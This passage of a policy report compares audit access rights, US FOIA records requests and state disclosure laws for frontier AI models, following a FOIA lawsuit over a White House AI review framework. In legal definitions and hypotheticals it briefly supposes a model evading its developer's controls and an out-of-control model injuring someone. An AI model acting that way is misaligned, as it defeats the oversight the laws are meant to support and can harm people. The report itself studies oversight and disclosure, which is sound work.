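# Audit access rights to frontier AI models and how they differ from disclosure law

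## Three routes to information about a frontier model

People outside an AI company can learn what it knows about its most capable models through three routes. An audit access right is a legal or contractual right to inspect the developer's models, documents, staff or systems. A records request lets a member of the public use a freedom of information law to demand documents that a government body holds. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish information or report it to a regulator without anyone having to ask.

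Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws define them as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with nearly all the evidence about its dangers. The developer's staff chose the training data, ran the safety tests, and can watch the model at work inside the company before any customer sees it. Outsiders can use the finished product and read what the company writes about it.

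AI companies understand the risks of frontier models better than the legislators who have to write rules about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. California responded by requiring the companies to produce evidence under SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). In the act's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

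Watching a model from outside may also be getting less informative. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that understanding why they act as they do is getting harder. Her institute campaigns for mandatory audits, so she has an interest in this claim. If she is right, developers' internal records matter more each year because models' public behavior explains less.

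Some of what a developer holds should stay secret. Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. A test report that quotes the prompts a tester used to get help making a pathogen could help a reader do the same. Developers also have trade secrets, which can include training methods. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A single document may contain both a result the public has good reason to know and a detail nobody should publish. The usual remedy is to redact the document, removing passages before publishing it or handing it over, but readers must then rely on the judgment of whoever removed them.

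### Who holds the information and who receives it

A records request goes to a government body and covers only records that body holds. In the United States anyone may make one, to a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or to a state body under the state's equivalent law. The requester receives copies of existing documents, except for anything the agency withholds under an exemption (a legal ground for withholding), and may publish them. FOIA does not apply to private companies, so a request cannot obtain test results that a developer has never sent to an agency. If a federal agency has tested the model itself, its report is a government record and a journalist can request it, though the agency may withhold some or all of it under an exemption.

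Under a disclosure duty, the legislature decides in advance what the developer must reveal, and the developer writes the text. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers report critical safety incidents to the office, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can read the company's published summaries but cannot compare them with the underlying results.

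These duties also cover only some safety risks. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. These provisions don't require a developer to tell the public that its model gives poor medical advice, even if the developer knows it does.

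An audit access right lets a particular auditor or regulator examine the developer's own files and sometimes its systems. An auditor may read unredacted documents on the company's premises, interview staff or run tests, but may not be allowed to take any documents away. The public sees only as much of the auditor's report as the terms of the audit allow. The auditor may therefore learn far more than someone who requests information or reads transparency reports, but be free to share much less of it.

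A right to audit access can come from a contract as well as a statute. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP reported that it focused largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An auditor under a voluntary arrangement is entitled to see only what the company has agreed to show.

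One document can show how the routes interact. Suppose that in 2028 a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, and its safety staff assess whether the model could get around the company's controls. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any such assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The agency can refuse to give a reporter that summary, because the Act exempts it from the state's freedom of information law. The reporter can read the developer's published framework, which describes in general terms how the company handles risks from internal use. The auditor whom the developer must hire can read the full assessment, if the audit reasonably requires it. The reporter can eventually read a redacted version of the auditor's report.

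Disclosure duties put company documents into government hands, but California and New York exempt the most sensitive ones, incident reports and internal-use assessments, from their public records laws. A state official may therefore know about a serious incident while the public has no right to the report. Only the official or an auditor can check the company's account against other evidence.

### Compliance, adequacy and evaluation

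An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's claims, practices or models against a standard and reports a conclusion. The value of that conclusion depends on the standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group's members would bear the cost of audits, but his point is sound because people use "audit" for quite different kinds of work.

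Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test, before each release, whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to add a filter that blocks such requests if the model scores above 60 percent. An audit of compliance checks whether the company followed this rule, including whether staff ran the test before release, what the model scored, and whether they added the filter if it was required. An audit of adequacy checks whether the rule is good enough, including whether 60 percent is a sensible threshold, whether the test resembles what a real attacker would do, and how often the filter fails. An evaluation measures what the model can do by giving it questions or tasks. It might produce a score of 71 percent, which is not by itself a judgment of the company.

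The developer could pass the compliance audit with a terrible rule, or fail it with an excellent one because a rushed team skipped a step. This gives companies some reason to promise little and to word their promises loosely. A compliance audit is still useful because, without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a published framework describes what the company does or only what it intended.

An Illinois Act requires compliance audits of large developers from 2028. Each year, an independent third party must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, and must assess its internal controls. That section requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the auditor judges each developer partly against its own rules. The section lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and incident response,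 but sets no maximum level of risk.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would require two kinds of audit. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with its framework. The very largest developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed auditor, to judge whether their framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

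This standard is loose if read as a comparison of expected values. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $10 billion a year and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 20, with an expected loss of $5 billion. The test allows more danger from more useful models, and nobody can reliably estimate either probability. The bill's text does not require anything stricter, though an IVO might apply a stricter standard, since each one would have to submit its own methods for approval before getting a license.

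Evaluation has a smaller role in the state laws. A large developer must summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. Under all three state laws, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send out an unreleased model for testing without first publishing a transparency report.

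Auditing and model evaluation overlap in practice. An auditor can check much of a developer's compliance from dated documents and interviews. But it is hard to judge whether its practices are adequate without knowing what the model can do, and for that the auditor must either trust the developer's evaluations or run new ones.

### The laws and whom they cover

The three state laws use the same two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. The computing threshold applies to the total used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the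 previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish frameworks or, in Illinois, undergo audits. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about a model on release and report critical safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would classify developers by both revenue and AI development costs over 36 months. A large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development costs, and a very large one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development costs. A company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in development costs would be large under the bill but not under the state laws. A laboratory with no revenue would meet neither definition, however much it spent.

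| Law | Coverage | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | Records of federal executive agencies | In force | Enacted 1966 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU; extra duties where a model poses "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | In force | Duties on model providers from 2 August 2025; European Commission's enforcement powers over them from 2 August 2026 |
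| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds as California | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
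| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Bill in House committee, under revision | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect. It took effect in January, as scheduled when the governor signed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois then became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Those audits are more than a year away,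 so for now outside auditors in the United States mostly depend on the developer's consent.

The federal bill is the least settled item in the table. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it was referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a clause barring new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, aimed at laws like the three in the table. By November the two sponsors' plans were diverging. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full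 text was not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026), citing Politico, reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would also require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next models with little human work, and to submit to audits of it. Unless Congress passes H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce a new one in a House with a Democratic majority.

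## How requests for government records work when the agency may withhold

The US government tests some frontier models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release. Older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center has since changed its name and stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. For now, a FOIA request is one of the few ways outsiders can seek its findings.

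In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy used FOIA to ask four agencies for the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would withhold all of them. This section uses the request as a running example because it has gone through most stages of the FOIA procedure.

### Which records a request can reach

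FOIA gives access to "agency records". In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that the term leaves out most private files, even those the government has paid for. Private doctors had used federal grants to run a long study of diabetes treatments, and critics wanted the raw patient data. The agency that funded the study had a right to take the data but had never exercised that right. The Court held that the data were not agency records because the agency had neither created nor obtained them.

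A regulator might have the power to inspect every file a developer owns, but the public would have no right to any of them until the regulator took a copy.

Nine years later, in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*, the Court set out when a document from outside becomes an agency record. The agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it when the request arrives. Control means that the document came to the agency in the course of its official work. A test report that a developer emails to CAISI would normally meet both conditions on arrival, even if every page is stamped "confidential", though the stamp may help the agency claim an exemption later.

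Lower courts also consider whether the supplier kept control of the document, for example by lending it on strict terms. If CAISI staff read the report on the developer's server and take no copy, their notes are probably the only agency records. A developer that wants to keep its documents from requesters therefore has a reason to prefer this arrangement. The arrangement may be unnecessary where a legislature has already exempted the filing, as California and New York have done for incident reports.

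FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. The Associated Press reported that officials had asked the testing center's staff to report informally to a White House office. If that office exists only to advise the president, FOIA doesn't cover its copies of the center's findings, but it still covers the center's own copies.

FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, but who counts as Congress for this purpose is disputed. At least one federal appeals court has extended the rule to individual members acting in their official capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), while others read it more narrowly.

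### From the request to the lawsuit

A requester writes to the agency, describes the records well enough for an official to find them, and follows the agency's filing rules. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked for messages between staff of the federal AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and members of the institute's outside consortium. It listed search terms, including "misinformation" and "harmful bias". Such terms make it easier to check afterwards whether the agency searched properly.

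Protect Democracy described the records it wanted by their content, asking for the framework's full text, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority behind the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software vulnerabilities. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, told the court under oath that she sent the requests on 7 August. Ten days later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told her that it could not accept a request as an attachment, so she had to paste the text into an email.

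An agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, and up to ten more in unusual circumstances. Someone with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. The agency must rule on that within ten calendar days. On the tenth day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office leading on the framework, wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", but it did not rule on expedited processing. By 1 September, the Treasury and the relevant Commerce bureau had not acknowledged the requests.

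Once an agency takes up a request, its staff search for the records. They must make a good-faith effort using methods likely to find the records, and the agency must prove they did so if the case goes to court, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Freedom of Information Act* guide. Staff then read the records they find and decide which passages fall under an exemption.

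An agency that finds an exempt passage in a document must still release any part that it can reasonably separate, unless the exempt and non-exempt parts are "inextricably intertwined", as a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado put it, quoting earlier cases. If a CAISI report contained a harmless summary and a dangerous appendix, the agency would have to release the summary.

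A requester who is refused can appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to answer. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester can usually go straight to court. El-Mallawany treated ONCD's message as a refusal to expedite and appealed the next day. She relied on a procedure in the office's first FOIA regulations, which were still a proposal. In *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director had invited comments on them until May. She had received no reply when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

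Protect Democracy sued early because Congress had until 30 September, unless it extended the deadline, to decide whether to renew a cybersecurity law that GOLD EAGLE depended on. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". The group asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, to speed up processing. Judges sometimes grant these. In February 2026, a federal judge in Washington ordered expedited processing of requests about the Justice Department's efforts to obtain voter data, according to Mealey's *Injunction Request Partially Granted In FOIA Row* (2026).

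Such an order gets the requester a faster answer, but the answer can still be a refusal. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September and narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement. ONCD's letter came 84 days after the original request and 59 days after the lawsuit.

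### Four exemptions that matter for AI

FOIA has nine exemptions. The two privacy exemptions made up 61 percent of all exemption claims in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Requests about frontier models are more likely to meet four others, which together made up about 14 percent of claims: Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (records that another statute protects), Exemption 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) and Exemption 5 (internal deliberations and other privileged material). ONCD used all four, according to Bot Mutiny's review of the letter and its attached index, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

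| Records ONCD withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about "trusted partners" with early access to a model, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 applies only if an official has properly classified the information under the president's executive order on secrecy. This could be a problem for the government, because El-Mallawany told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. A spokesperson later said that the White House would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone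 has requested it, but they must do so document by document, with a senior official taking part or directing the work. Whether Exemption 1 covers the framework may therefore depend on when it was classified.

ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to block it. A policy for reviewing AI models doesn't look much like either. Some passages might qualify, such as any that describe a particular vulnerability, but the government would need to explain how the statute covers all seven pages.

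Exemption 5 covers memos within or between agencies that a litigant could not normally obtain from the government in a lawsuit. It includes the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice given before a decision so that officials can speak frankly. Agencies don't have to use this privilege, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns against secrecy, complains that they use it to hide embarrassing material. It cites a recent case in which a federal housing agency claimed the privilege for employees' conversations with AI.

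The executive order fits this privilege well because it is a draft and contains discussion with government lawyers, but the framework doesn't. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had finished the framework and went over it in meetings with companies. The privilege covers advice that leads up to a policy, but generally not the policy an agency adopts. A document shared with outside companies may also fall outside the exemption, which is limited to memos within or between agencies.

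ONCD has a stronger argument in the presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president and can cover final documents as well as drafts. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts have treated this privilege as harder to overcome than others. CBS News also reported that in a separate case, over a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the government's claims of deliberative process and attorney-client privilege this fall but was still weighing the presidential claim. The privilege seems a poor fit for a framework written for companies to follow, unless the seven pages also record advice to the president.

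### How a judge checks the withholding

A judge can review an agency's decision to withhold records "de novo", which means afresh, without the deference courts often give the government in other disputes. The agency has the burden of proof, and the judge may read the records in private, according to the statute as reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 552. Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*. A requester who knows nothing about a document can therefore win if the agency fails to justify withholding it.

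Agencies usually try to meet the burden with sworn declarations. A declaration is enough if it gives reasonably specific reasons that fit the exemption and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this test in *U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025* (Hall Approved, 2025). In Protect Democracy's case, the White House's remarks about unclassified material could count as contrary evidence.

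The same court created the withholding index in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for government evaluations of how agencies managed their personnel. Unlike the officials who refused him, Vaughn and the judge had not read the documents, so they could not test a general claim that the documents were exempt. The court required the government to itemize what it was withholding and tie each part to an exemption and a reason. An index entry now typically gives a document's date, type, author and subject.

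An index of withheld records can help a requester even when the agency releases none of them. ONCD's index gave the framework's title, length and date, and it listed a draft executive order as the record on legal authority. It listed no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had requested any that companies had received. Protect Democracy can now ask whether the office searched properly or whether companies joined without written terms.

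ONCD also gave a single reason for withholding all 28 messages to AI labs: the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. Judges accept a single explanation for similar documents, but this one covers only the names. The office could redact those and release the rest, unless the rest is also exempt. It said it could not reasonably separate any releasable material from the exempt material in the 60 pages. Judges have to make their own finding on that point. They could read 60 pages in private quickly, but they don't have to, and they tend to give considerable weight to officials' declarations about national security.

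Since 2016, an agency may withhold information that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Congress took this "foreseeable harm" test from an earlier Justice Department policy, according to the department's guide to the Act. Because of the second condition, the test does little to limit withholding under Exemption 3, which covers information that other laws already forbid agencies to release.

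The test has had the most effect on Exemption 5. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required the agency to explain concretely how releasing the particular material would damage future deliberations. General warnings about discouraging frank discussion were not enough. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes another case, in which a court found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had not justified withholding documents because it never explained what harm their release would do.

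*Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024) is closer to AI auditing. Journalists requested an independent monitor's report on whether the bank HSBC was following a settlement with prosecutors. A lower court let the government withhold the whole report under the exemption for bank supervision. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. If a federal agency obtained an audit of an AI developer, a requester could cite this decision to argue for a similar examination of foreseeable harm, but would face different exemptions.

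### Commercial information and the company that supplied it

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. For decades, courts usually asked whether disclosing the information would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. After the newspaper won at trial, the department did not appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case.

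The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. A developer can easily meet this standard. If it keeps its internal cyberattack tests secret and sends them to CAISI under an agreement that promises confidentiality, the tests are confidential, even if a competitor would gain little from reading them.

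Lower courts have partly restored the requirement to show harm by applying the 2016 test, which the Supreme Court did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the request predated it. They disagree about what interest Exemption 4 protects. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a California federal judge held that it protects confidentiality itself. On that view, the 2016 test adds almost nothing, since any disclosure destroys confidentiality. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., disagreed that year in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* and required the agency to explain how disclosure would harm the supplier's economic or business interests. The federal appeals court in New York also focused on commercial interests in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), but it let the agency withhold the disputed drug company information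 because release would have hurt the company competitively.

The second reading is better, because the first makes Congress's harm test pointless for this exemption. But that reading is hard to apply to AI safety records. Suppose a developer's report shows that its model helps novices plan cyberattacks. Publishing the training method described in the report would help rivals, which is clearly commercial harm. Publishing the finding about cyberattacks might drive away customers by showing them that the model is dangerous. Under the old competitive-harm test, the D.C. Circuit did not count damage that came only from embarrassment or bad publicity. It is less clear whether the same limit applies to foreseeable harm. An agency may also argue that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law on disclosing business secrets, prohibits the release.

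The government's own test results are harder to withhold under Exemption 4. If CAISI runs a test and calculates a score, it has created the score rather than obtained it from the developer. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York used similar reasoning to reject an Exemption 4 claim over the central bank's records of its emergency loans. CAISI could still redact details the developer supplied, or claim a different exemption.

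A company usually learns about a request for information it supplied before the agency releases it. Executive Order 12600, from 1987, requires agencies to notify the company when they may have to disclose its confidential commercial information, and to give it time to object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it must explain why and tell the company the release date in advance, which gives the company time to go to court.

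The Supreme Court set the rules for these suits in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler wanted to stop the government from releasing reports on the company's employment of women and minorities. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, so a company cannot use FOIA itself to block a release. But it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, forbids the disclosure. The judge generally reviews the agency's reasoning on the existing record, and the company has to show that the decision was unlawful. An agency that wants to release a developer's report may therefore face months of litigation.

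### Delay and backlog

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests in fiscal year 2025, the most ever, and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice. They ended the year with 339,671 overdue requests, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Simple requests took an average of 49 days. Appeals took an average of 94 days, and the number of overdue appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Agencies spent $50.7 million on FOIA litigation, about 8 percent of their total FOIA costs.

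Full-time FOIA staff also fell by 16 percent in a year across 25 large departments and agencies, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). NOTUS reported that the Department of Energy's backlog rose from 1,629 to 2,277 requests.

A requester interested in AI should expect less success than the overall figures suggest. Of the requests they decided on the merits, agencies granted 19 percent in full and 75 percent in part, and refused 6 percent completely. But the Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, many from people seeking their own immigration files, which have little in common with a request for a national security policy on frontier models. Agencies also ruled on 91 percent of requests for expedited processing within ten days, but none of Protect Democracy's four agencies ruled that quickly.

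ONCD's backlog appears manageable. The office reported that in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 it received 13 requests, processed 110 and had 144 overdue (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that pace, it could clear the overdue requests in about four months. The refusal is a larger obstacle for Protect Democracy, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on it by early November.

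### The British and European versions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure more often than the American Act does. Some of its exemptions are absolute, including one for information from the intelligence agencies. Many others, including those for commercial interests and national security, are qualified, so a public body may withhold the information only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The Act covers the government department that contains the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Officials answering a request for one of the institute's reports might have to release commercially sensitive test results if the public interest in knowing about a model's dangers were strong enough. Under US law, commercial information that meets Exemption 4 and the harm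 test stays secret however much the public would benefit from seeing it.

If a British government department upholds its refusal on internal review, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The Commissioner can read the withheld material and order its release, subject to appeal to a tribunal.

In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents, and companies registered there, access to documents that the main EU institutions hold. This includes documents the institutions have received, so it can cover a developer's filing with the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of "inspections, investigations and audits", unless an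 overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The applicant generally has to demonstrate that interest.

After a first refusal, the applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. EU judges have let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing certain kinds of files would cause harm, such as those from merger investigations. If they extended that presumption to the AI Office's investigations, applicants would find it much harder to obtain the information developers had given the office.

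## What developers must publish or report, and what they may redact

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and must report other information confidentially, only to the state. Most of the wording is the same in all three laws, but a few differences affect how much the public or the state learns.

### What developers must publish

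The three laws list the same ten topics for a large developer's framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and Illinois uses the same word. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A developer might tell California only that outside experts test its models for biological risks before release. New York could reasonably ask what the experts test and which results would delay a release, though its statute doesn't define "in detail".

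California let developers decide most of what their disclosures contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors list the disclosures' level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

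The frameworks companies wrote before any of these laws applied left out a lot. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Common omissions included numerical limits on acceptable risk and conditions for pausing development. A company with a low score may follow practices that its framework doesn't mention, and the framework could still comply with the new laws, which don't require numerical limits.

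Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore relax a safety threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March, and explain the change on 31 March. Until then, readers would have to spot the change from the release report.

For smaller developers, that report need only include a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put these facts in their product documentation anyway. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, a technical document often published with a new model.

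Only Illinois requires large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which could let researchers collect results from many models automatically but won't make vague summaries more specific. Illinois also sets no delayed start for release reports, so they become mandatory there in January 2027, a year before frameworks. Large developers will presumably summarize the assessments they made under their California frameworks.

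The developer writes the summaries, so it chooses what to emphasize. All three states limit that choice mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could also cover a blog post. If a company ran five tests for cyberattack capability and summarized only the four that its model passed, the state could argue that the summary was misleading. The company could defend a statement that was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

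New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer files its business names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. These filings help officials find the responsible company but do not describe how its models behave.

### What developers must report in confidence

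A model that a company keeps for its own use does not require a release report. The state may learn about it only through confidential reports, and the three laws differ most on these.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
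| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies |
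| State's annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | First due by 1 January 2029 |

If a developer's staff learn on a Monday that an out-of-control model has injured someone, the developer must tell New York and Illinois by Thursday but might have two weeks to tell California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

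The incident report can be brief. The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to send logs, explain the cause or describe a fix. It may, but need not, amend the report when it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

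The duty to report internal-use risks applies to summaries of "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. It might still violate the law, because its framework must describe how it assesses these risks and it must follow the framework. Officials reading a summary can't tell what the developer left out unless they obtain the assessment itself.

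California lawmakers originally planned to make these assessments public. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed amendments to the bill that removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements and required companies to send confidential summaries to the state. Companies therefore do not have to publish assessments of models they use before, or instead of, releasing them.

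The confidential reports reach the public only as anonymized, aggregated information about incidents in an annual state report. This may not reveal much, because there are only a few frontier developers. If California received two reports in a year, one about a stolen model and the other about a weapon, almost any useful detail could identify the companies. The state must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

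### How a developer redacts a published document

Section 10(g) of the Illinois Act sets the rules for redacting published documents. Suppose a developer drafts a release report on a model that helped novices complete seven of the twelve steps in a simulated attempt to make a virus. The draft lists the steps, quotes the most effective prompts, and describes a new training method that improved the model's biology skills.

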